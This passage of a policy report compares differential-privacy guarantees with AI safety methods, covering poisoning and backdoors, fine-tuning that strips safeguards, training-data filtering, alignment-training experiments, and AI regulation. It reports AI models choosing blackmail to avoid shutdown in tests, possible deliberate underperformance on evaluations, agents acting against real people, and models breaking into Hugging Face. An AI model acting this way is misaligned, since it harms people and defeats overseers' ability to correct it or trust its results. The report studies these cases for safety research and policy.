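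One objection to the paper's design is that a system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that training would score it only against a fixed dataset, and that later observations could enter only a future training run. Another is that some predictions bring about what they predict, as a forecast of a bank run can. If several forecasts would each come true once published, ordinary code outside the predictor would choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit. A harder objection is that the predictor might represent a danger internally without revealing it. The design requires it to state its reasons as sentences and assign each a probability, so that reasons that do not support the conclusion raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because a network might hold information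 that it cannot express in words.

The theorem covers only harm that arises from hidden goals in the predictor itself, not mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It also defines danger by what the training data imply, so it does not count hazards that the data do not reveal. The risks of separate answers do not add up as epsilons do. The guardrail limits the estimated risk of each answer, but Bengio and colleagues must separately assume that many acceptable answers together stay within the overall limit. They leave open what happens when several predictors interact.

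Researchers could test the claim by training many predictors and searching each band for dangerous ones. As in a privacy audit, finding many would refute a small R, but finding none would not confirm it. The paper also suggests that noise during training might lower C. Nobody knows how much noise that would take, whereas a developer who uses DP-SGD can calculate the required amount in advance.

### Every model that altered data could produce

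In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) study the narrower question of which models training could return if someone changed a limited part of the training data. Their method calculates a region that contains all of these models.

Take a model with one parameter w and the training numbers 2, 4, 4 and 6. Each training step moves w halfway towards their mean, so w goes from 0 to 2 and then to 3. Suppose an attacker can replace any one number with another between 0 and 10. The mean then lies between 2.5 and 6, so w lies between 1.25 and 3 after one step, and between 1.875 and 4.5 after two. If every value in the final range is acceptable, no such replacement can produce an unacceptable model.

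For a neural network, the method tracks a range for each parameter through every training step, much as verifiers track ranges through the layers of a trained network. The ranges are valid but can be wider than necessary, so the method may fail to certify training that is robust.

The result covers every model in the region, so it applies to the model in use without any need to reason from a probability over training runs. This is useful against poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Sosnin and colleagues cite earlier attacks that caused errors of the attacker's choosing by poisoning 1 per cent of the data, and others that planted a backdoor in a system for detecting road lanes.

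Differential privacy also limits poisoning, because adding one record can raise the probability of any outcome from p to at most e^epsilon × p + delta. At VaultGemma's epsilon of 2, one poisoned sequence could raise the chance of a harmful model from 1 in a million to at most about 7.4 in a million. The limit weakens quickly if the attacker adds several sequences.

Both methods limit how much altered data can change the result, and neither shows that the original result was safe.

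### Why later training can undo safety

Post-processing cannot weaken a DP guarantee because it treats the output the same way whether or not a person's record was in the data. But it can make a safe model dangerous. A procedure that discards the model it receives and returns a dangerous one reveals nothing about the training data, so it preserves privacy but not safety. All post-processing would preserve safety only if the definition of safety counted every model as safe, or none.

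A developer might still pursue the weaker goal of ensuring that starting from its model saves an attacker little work. Ordinary safety training, which usually means fine-tuning a pretrained model to refuse harmful requests, does not achieve this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reports the view that this fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. Researchers have also designed safeguards to resist tampering, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further fine-tuning consistently undoes them within several hundred steps or fewer.

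Fine-tuning can disable a safeguard even when the person doing it intends no harm. O'Brien's team tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon made it ineffective. A company could do this without noticing when it adapts a downloaded model to its own documents.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

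O'Brien and his co-authors therefore tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. They removed biology text that might help someone make a weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, about 8.4 per cent of the main training text. A looser filter used a small classifier to review flagged documents in the last stage of training, and it kept nearly half of them. The classifier added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

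The researchers tested the models with harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. On the harder version of this test, the filtered models scored near chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted substantially for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge.

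Filtering training data is the closest safety has come to a guarantee like differential privacy. If a filter judges each document on its own and removes one before training, adding or deleting that document cannot change the model. The training algorithm therefore has an epsilon of 0 for that document. By post-processing immunity, nobody can recover the document's contents from the weights without information from another source.

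That last condition is easier to meet in medicine than in biology. A hospital can keep its patients' records secret, but an attacker can find or write texts on viruses and use them for fine-tuning. The guarantee also does not cover documents that the filter missed or facts that a model can infer from the documents that remain.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, as it would be if the model had a search tool. Circuit breaking reduced this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt. Also, 10,000 steps is not very much, since the attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics processors and a determined attacker could continue. Good training text may be harder to obtain than computing time, since the benchmark and its accompanying documents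 cost over $200,000 to make.

The results also come from small models and multiple-choice questions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering out individual tokens became more effective as models grew. It cautions that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for conduct. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that facts about a virus come from a small set of documents, whereas being rude or willing to help with a crime does not require precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering cannot ensure that an AI agent will refuse to blackmail someone.

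### How well alignment training carries over

Developers rely on alignment training, which uses examples, documents and rewards, to make a model behave as they intend. The evidence that it works is experimental. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's attempts to fix a fault in Claude 4, a family of models that sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They attribute most of the fault to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests had the model use software tools.

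The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

| Added training examples | Tokens | Average misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 per cent |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | About 30 million | 15 per cent |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | 3 per cent |
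| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | 1 per cent |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1 per cent |

In the last set of examples, the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so the training was quite unlike the test. Training on this set achieved the same result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as the rate rose to 19 per cent when the team skipped a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

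In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories of AI systems behaving well lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that alignment training can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but it is far from showing that the effects would survive anything a later developer might do.

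Training on scenarios like the test lowered the test score without improving results on the separate assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate close to zero. It still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. An outsider who saw only the blackmail scores could not have told the two cases apart. Kutasov and colleagues disclosed which released models had been trained on the scenarios, information that readers need to interpret the scores.

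The effect of alignment training also depends on what came before it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification of their intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specifications. A DP guarantee for fine-tuning holds whatever model the developer starts from, but a safety guarantee for alignment training would have to account for the starting model, and so cover pretraining too.

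Kutasov's team ran most of its experiments on Claude's Sonnet and Haiku models. Anthropic has applied the methods to every Claude model released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but the team has no systematic evidence of how well the methods work as models become more capable. The team does not fully understand why its best methods work, and it says its tests cannot rule out situations in which Claude would cause serious harm. A developer who applies the same methods to a new model therefore must test that model to learn whether they worked.

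## Whether regulating management has reduced harm in other industries

Nobody can yet guarantee that alignment training will work on the next model. Regulators of factories and oil rigs have long faced similar uncertainty, and many responded with management-based rules, which leave each firm to plan its own controls. Researchers have rarely tested whether these rules reduce harm. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a 2018 National Academy of Sciences report, identified only one study that could support a causal link.

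### Plans to cut toxic chemicals

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, studied laws that 14 US states adopted in the 1990s, which required factories to plan how they would reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. She followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country. She compared the change in releases at plants covered by these laws with the change at plants elsewhere, so that a nationwide fall caused by a recession or a new technology would not count as an effect of the laws.

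Controlling for other factors, she found that plants under planning laws had cut their releases by about 30 per cent compared with the others. They were also more likely to have changed their processes to produce less waste, which is called source reduction. This makes the result more believable, because other research links source reduction to lower releases. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* estimates that an average source-reduction project cuts releases of the chemicals it targets by 9 to 16 per cent in its first year. Two projects at the upper figure, or four at the lower, would cut a plant's releases by about 30 per cent if they covered all its chemicals. Changing raw materials had a large effect, but the researchers detected none from better inventory control.

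Bennear measured pollution by the pounds of chemicals that plants reported to a federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants estimate these figures themselves, so a planning law might change the reports as well as the pollution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Pounds are also a rough measure of harm, since some chemicals are far more toxic than others. The states with planning laws were not chosen at random, and they may have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways too.

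After six years, plants in the states with planning laws no longer showed a statistically significant improvement. Perhaps they made the cheap changes first and then treated the plan as paperwork, a pattern that the National Academy of Sciences considers a general risk of these rules. If duties on AI developers worked the same way, a study of their first few years would overstate their lasting effect.

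### Hazard analysis in food plants

Fruit juice is a second good test. In 1999, unpasteurised orange juice contaminated with *Salmonella* made 423 people ill in the United States and Canada and contributed to one death. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then extended HACCP, the system of hazard analysis already used in meat plants, to juice makers. The rule took effect between 2002 and 2004, depending on the size of the business.

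In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, Minor and Parrett (2017) used national records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. Like Bennear, they compared changes over time in a group affected by the rule with changes in a group that was not. They estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year.

FDA (2001) had predicted that the juice rule would prevent at least 6,000 illnesses. The measured effect is about 8 per cent of that, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The agency estimated all illness from juice, which it put at 16,000 to 48,000 cases a year, whereas national records include only reported cases. The rule may therefore have prevented many more illnesses than the study could count.

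The estimate also rests on few events. *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005* counts 21 outbreaks in 11 years, or about two a year. At that rate, about one year in seven would have no outbreaks by chance. The 1999 outbreak caused almost as many illnesses as the rule is supposed to prevent in a year.

The food evidence supports planning combined with a measurable limit, but cannot show how much planning would achieve alone, because producers had to do both. Besides planning, juice makers covered by the rule must cut the number of dangerous microbes in their product to at most one hundred-thousandth of the original, according to guidance from the Minnesota Department of Agriculture. An inspector can check this performance standard without reading the plan. The government also introduced limits on bacteria for meat plants alongside their planning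 duties. Coglianese and Lazer report that foodborne illness fell at first after federal food rules took effect, but caution against treating the rules as the cause.

### Chemical plants and oil rigs

In 1992, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals to adopt process safety management. They must analyse how an accident could happen, write operating procedures, train staff and maintain equipment. Over roughly the next decade, insurance claims for damage at major chemical plants fell by 40 per cent. The figure comes from insurers, who have reason to count claims carefully, but nobody compared these plants with similar ones outside the rule, so better equipment might explain the fall instead.

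Accidents are also too rare to reveal much about a single plant. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash describe Paul Kleindorfer's analysis of nearly 2,000 chemical accidents at more than 15,000 plants. At least 13,000 of those plants must have had no accident, and many may have been lucky. Kleindorfer found that economic, regulatory and community factors all affected accident rates. This suggests that outside pressure matters, but his analysis does not isolate the effect of planning.

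Firms can also comply in ways that increase the danger. One study found that some small firms stored chemicals off-site, sometimes in unsafe conditions, to stay below the threshold for regulation. Offshore workers use the term "pencil-whipping" for safety records that bear little relation to practice.

OSHA's rule applied to BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that staff there had often ticked off safety requirements that they had not met. Managers had also been reassured by a low rate of personal injuries, although trips and falls have different causes from explosions.

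Even a perfect count of disasters would take too long to be useful. Suppose an industry has one catastrophe every 20 years on average. If a new rule has no effect, there is a 61 per cent chance that the next decade will pass without a catastrophe. If the rule halves the risk, the chance rises only to 78 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence that the rule works. Many observers thought that US offshore drilling rules were working well until the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. Those rules mostly prescribed specific precautions, so the problem is not limited to rules about management.

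Norway's offshore regulator counts precursors to major accidents, such as gas leaks, fires and losses of well control. It combines them into an index, which suggests the risk of a major accident fell by about half in a decade. The National Academy of Sciences notes that major accidents have been too rare to check the index against, and that it is unclear how much of any fall was due to Norway's management rules.

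### Conditions for success

The conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise also covered voluntary schemes and requirements that companies impose on their suppliers. The effects ranged from clearly positive to nonexistent. In one voluntary programme, about 300 metal-finishing firms reported large environmental improvements since 1992, but much of the improvement came before the programme began in 1998. An observer who didn't know the start date could easily have credited the programme with all of it.

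Participants disagreed about whether a management system changes a firm or only shows that its managers already care. Firms that adopt a system because they want to run themselves well may improve even without it. If so, forcing the same system on reluctant firms will achieve less than the volunteers' results suggest. Bennear's study is more useful than most on this point because the laws applied to willing and unwilling plants alike.

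Management rules also require expertise from both firms and regulators, according to the National Academy of Sciences. British and Norwegian regulators examine an operator's safety plan before work begins, suggest improvements, and later send specialists to check whether staff are following it. Britain charges operators for the time this takes. US offshore inspectors make more than 20,000 inspections a year, often visiting several sites in a day with a checklist, so their agency relies on outside auditors to review management systems. An inspector who watches the work is more likely to notice a false record than one who only reads the record, but the academy does not claim that the European approach has been shown to prevent more disasters.

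### Process evidence for aircraft software

Aviation engineers have argued for decades about whether a careful development process is evidence that software is safe. Regulators accept a standard called DO-178C as a way to show that an airliner's software is fit for certification. Its objectives are stricter for software whose failure would have worse consequences. For the most critical software, developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and show that the tests exercise each condition that can change a decision in the program. The standard therefore requires testing the product, but many of its objectives concern how people planned, reviewed and recorded the work.

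Defenders can point to a good safety record and to the lack of an alternative. Regulators want a catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight with one aircraft.

Critics reply that following the process does not establish a failure rate either. *Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 report from the US National Academies, argued that developers should state exactly which properties their software has and provide evidence for each. It still described a rigorous process as necessary, because without one nobody could trust the chain of evidence. Airliners' good safety record does not settle the dispute, because pilots, backup systems and accident investigations also prevent crashes.

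The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, exposed a limit of this kind of evidence. The software was doing what its requirements specified when it repeatedly pushed each aircraft's nose down after a single sensor gave false readings. Checking code against requirements cannot reveal that a requirement is dangerous, which is a reason to assess the whole aircraft as well as the software.

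The method would be harder still to apply to a language model. A programmer can link a line of code to the requirement it serves, but nobody can do this for the billions of weights in a neural network.

### Measuring harm from AI

Coglianese and Crum write that management-based regulation has "proven effective" in a variety of other industries, and they cite the pollution and juice studies to support using it for AI. They also say that good results are never guaranteed, which fits the evidence better because, although both studies found a benefit, one benefit faded within six years and the other came from a rule that also limited microbes.

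Both also had something to count. AI has possible equivalents for each of the measures used in other industries, with difficulties of their own:

| Measure in another industry | Nearest measure for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds of chemicals released | Share of sampled conversations with a specified harmful answer | Covers only harms that a reviewer can recognise |
| Reported cases of illness | Reported injuries, frauds and other incidents | A rise may reflect better reporting |
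| Gas leaks and other precursors | Cases in which an AI agent gets around a restriction | Nobody knows how often these lead to disaster |
| Accidents per flight hour | Failures per completed task | Models and their uses change quickly |

Coglianese and Crum propose a mandatory, central system for reporting AI incidents, which they compare to US aviation's anonymous reporting of dangerous behaviour by pilots. A private organisation called AIAAIC already keeps a public collection of incidents. The mandatory system could also collect near misses, such as the AI Security Institute's cyber evaluation in which agents acted against real people. Regulators would have to avoid favouring whatever is easiest to count, because a fall in offensive chatbot answers might be as poor a guide to the risk of a catastrophe as Texas City's injury rate was.

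It would also be hard to find a comparison group. Bennear could compare states because each factory is in one state. A frontier developer usually offers the same model across the country, so a single state's law may change what everyone receives. There are few frontier developers, and a federal law would probably cover them all at once. A juice plant also repeats much the same process every day and can correct it after a bad batch, whereas a frontier developer releases a few models, each trained differently. The worst events it fears have never happened, and if none happened after a law passed, that would not show whether the law had reduced the risk.

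Regulators could learn more about the many companies that build AI into ordinary products. If duties began at different times for firms of different sizes, as they did for juice makers, researchers could compare rates of fraud or wrong medical advice between firms already covered and firms not yet covered. For the few frontier developers, closer observation is more practical. The US nuclear regulator permanently stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and doing something similar for so few companies would not take many people. Inspectors could not measure how much a management duty reduced the risk of a catastrophe, but they could see whether the developer was carrying out its plan.

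## What current AI rules attach their duties to

An inspector can check whether a developer is carrying out its risk plan only if some rule requires a plan. By December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring one, and six companies had made similar promises to the White House. Other rules concern properties of the finished model, such as how well it can break into computers, and a few concern training. The table lists the main rules by type. "High-risk systems" are those used for purposes that the EU's AI Act treats as sensitive, such as screening job applicants.

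| Rule | Training process | Finished model | Developer's management |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Quality of the training data | Accuracy and robustness | Risk and quality management |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Documentation, public summary of the data | Evaluation and adversarial testing | Risk mitigation, incident reports |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | None | Published risk assessment of each new model | Published safety framework, which the developer must follow |
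| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | None | Government access before release | None |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Monitoring during training | Monitoring during deployment | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee |
| EU data protection law | Legal basis for using personal data | Resistance to extraction, if the developer calls the model anonymous | Records that support the claim |
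| NIST guidelines on differential privacy (non-binding) | Unit of protection, epsilon, correct algorithm | None | Security and access to the data |

None of these rules requires a developer to train with differential privacy or sets a maximum epsilon.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and revise the analysis as data come in after release. Article 17 also requires a quality management system with written procedures on 13 matters, including design, testing, data handling and who is responsible for what.

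Two requirements in Article 9 come close to a standard for results. The risk that remains after the provider's measures must be acceptable, and the provider must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance. But the Act gives no figure for either, so each provider proposes its own. One maker of recruitment software might decide that wrongly rejecting 2 per cent of qualified applicants is appropriate, and another might choose 10 per cent.

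Other duties in the Act concern the product and its data. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which an outsider could test. Article 10 requires training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. An inspector could not check this from the weights and would need the dataset.

Providers do not have to meet any of these duties yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until August 2028. The European Parliament's official summary, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), says the delay allows time to put the necessary technical standards in place. Such standards could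 limit a provider's freedom to choose its own thresholds. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment did not withdraw any duty already in force, and it added two prohibited practices.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

The delay did not affect general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for every provider of such a model: to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

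Article 55, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires these providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Providers evaluate the finished model, but their duty is to carry out the evaluation and act on the risks. Article 55 sets no score that the model must reach.

The technical documentation is the nearest thing in these rules to a record of training. It must describe the training methods, the main design choices, the amount of computation, and where the data came from, but a verifier could not use it to replay any part of the run. The public summary is even less detailed. Under the Commission's template, a large developer lists the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it scraped, by amount of content taken. A newspaper may learn that the developer collected pages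 from its website, but not whether a particular article was used to train the model.

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety and security framework, define risk levels by measurable capabilities, and decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Code therefore requires signatories to have a standard for results but lets them decide most of what that standard contains. Developers that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that they do.

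### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It combines the training threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise with a test of company size, which is closer to what they propose.

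A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, so the law covers some harms that could occur before release.

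SB 53 requires developers to state their thresholds for dangerous capabilities but does not say how strict those thresholds must be. A developer could comply fully by publishing a lenient threshold and respecting it, while a competitor that published stricter promises would have more ways to break the law. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits how far a developer can exaggerate its precautions.

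New York's RAISE Act came closer to regulating the trained model itself. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban and follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

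The ban would have addressed the complaint by Americans for Responsible Innovation that no law requires safety practices to be adequate. But a court would have had to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is unreasonable, with no accepted way to measure that risk. New York instead adopted a duty that is easier to enforce, but a developer can meet it with a model that is still dangerous.

### Government access before release

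Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), classifies models by what they can do. It directs US agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

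The order does not require developers to keep or hand over a record of training. Testers can show that a model can break into a network without one. The record matters much more when a model does badly, because the model might be underperforming on purpose, which the inspectors in Taylor and colleagues' exercise could not reliably detect. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects that participating companies may face probing questions about training data and red-teaming. It also warns of gaps if large developers decline to participate, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

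The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain information about it. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on them. It is harder to see why the rules themselves should be secret. Without the rules, outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers or whether the government applies it evenly.

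Conner (2026) describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October) and makes the full argument in an earlier article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress). Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do, because a company that has seen the government act against a competitor is not free to refuse.

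However, the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. OpenAI also agreed to the request, and the Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, "voluntary" poorly describes what happened to Anthropic. Two companies' experience over one summer is weak evidence of a settled system, but other developers would be unwise to ignore it.

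If the rules amount to licensing, the licence depends mainly on the finished model's abilities, which later training can change. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that any trigger, whether a published amount of computation or a classified test, should only be a first screen. Regulators would also need to detect significant changes after the main training run, because fine-tuning can add abilities with little extra computation.

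### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
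2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord resembles management-based regulation, but it is not regulation. The first layer covers training, which the US state laws barely do, but each company decides what its controls should detect and how much risk is too much. The auditor assesses whether the controls are working, not whether the model is safe.

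In December the companies agreed with the government that each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors will therefore start a month before the deadline for the standards they need to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

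President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves room for later laws. If Congress enacted the four layers unchanged, a company that violated them could face penalties, but the law would still contain no standard for the model.

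### When a trained model counts as anonymous

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer benefits if its model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, concluded in December 2024 that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous (Opinion 28/2024). It rejected the argument that such models are always anonymous because their weights are only numbers.

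The opinion sets two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Both conditions describe the finished model, but much of the evidence the EDPB lists concerns how the model was developed. Authorities can examine how the developer chose and cleaned its data and whether it used privacy-preserving training, such as differential privacy. They can also look at code reviews, audits, and tests against membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. The EDPB cautions that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. This matches the theory of privacy audits,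 in which failed attacks cannot confirm a guarantee.

This mixture of evidence suits the question better than any single kind, because an epsilon covers attacks nobody has invented yet and a test may reveal a fault in the code. But "insignificant" has no numerical threshold, and a small epsilon is not enough if it protects the wrong unit. VaultGemma's epsilon, for example, protects sequences of text, whereas the opinion concerns people.

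NIST Special Publication 800-226, by Near and colleagues, gives guidelines for assessing differential privacy claims. It arranges a claim as a pyramid, with epsilon and the unit of protection at the top, the algorithm and its implementation further down, and security and control of the original data towards the bottom. Each level depends on those beneath it, so a low epsilon gives little protection if an intruder can copy the raw records. The guidelines are advisory, and a developer does not break the law by ignoring them.

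The EDPB also considered a developer that trained a model on personal data unlawfully and then made it truly anonymous. Data protection law would not apply to later use of the model, so the unlawful training should not affect that use, although an authority could still penalise the developer for the training. A patient whose record was used could therefore have a valid complaint about the training, but not about the model under this law.

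In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* that coded data may be personal for an organisation that can identify the people concerned but not for one that cannot. The case was not about AI, but by the same reasoning a model might be personal data for a developer that kept the training set and anonymous for a hospital that has only the weights. The Digital Omnibus on AI made a narrower change, extending the legal basis for processing some data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

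### What would show a breach

If the AI Office suspects that a developer has not done the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires, it can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, order corrective measures and impose fines. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

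If the developer has no record of any test, the breach is plain. A weak test is harder to judge because the two sides can dispute what the state of the art was. If the office runs its own evaluation and finds a dangerous ability that the developer missed, that is evidence of poor testing but not proof, since careful testers miss things too. The office also has limited capacity for such work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

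The office can act only on what it knows. After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, along with complaint forms for the public and for companies that build on others' models.

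A breach of SB 53 would be harder for outsiders to detect. Suppose a developer's framework promises three weeks of red-teaming before every release, and the company stops after one. The weights would be no different from those of a model that passed the full three weeks. The evidence would be in schedules, messages and test logs. California's attorney general could seek these in an investigation, and an employee could report them under the law's whistleblower protections. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A researcher who gets usable instructions for a pathogen out of the model has found a serious danger, but not necessarily a breach, because the developer may have done everything its framework promised.

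Outsiders are better able to challenge a claim that a model is anonymous. Anyone who extracts a patient's record from the training data by querying the model has strong evidence against the claim, without seeing any internal documents. Under the EDPB's opinion, an authority can also find that the developer has failed in its duty of accountability if the documentation does not show effective measures to make the model anonymous, even if no attack has succeeded.

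That rule puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence, which neither SB 53 nor the White House accord does for a claim that a model is safe. It works only if the authority checks more than the documents. The documents for Backpropagation Clipping would have shown a low epsilon, but the error was in the code. European privacy authorities can order a developer to provide the information they need for an investigation, and for a claim about epsilon that should include the code.
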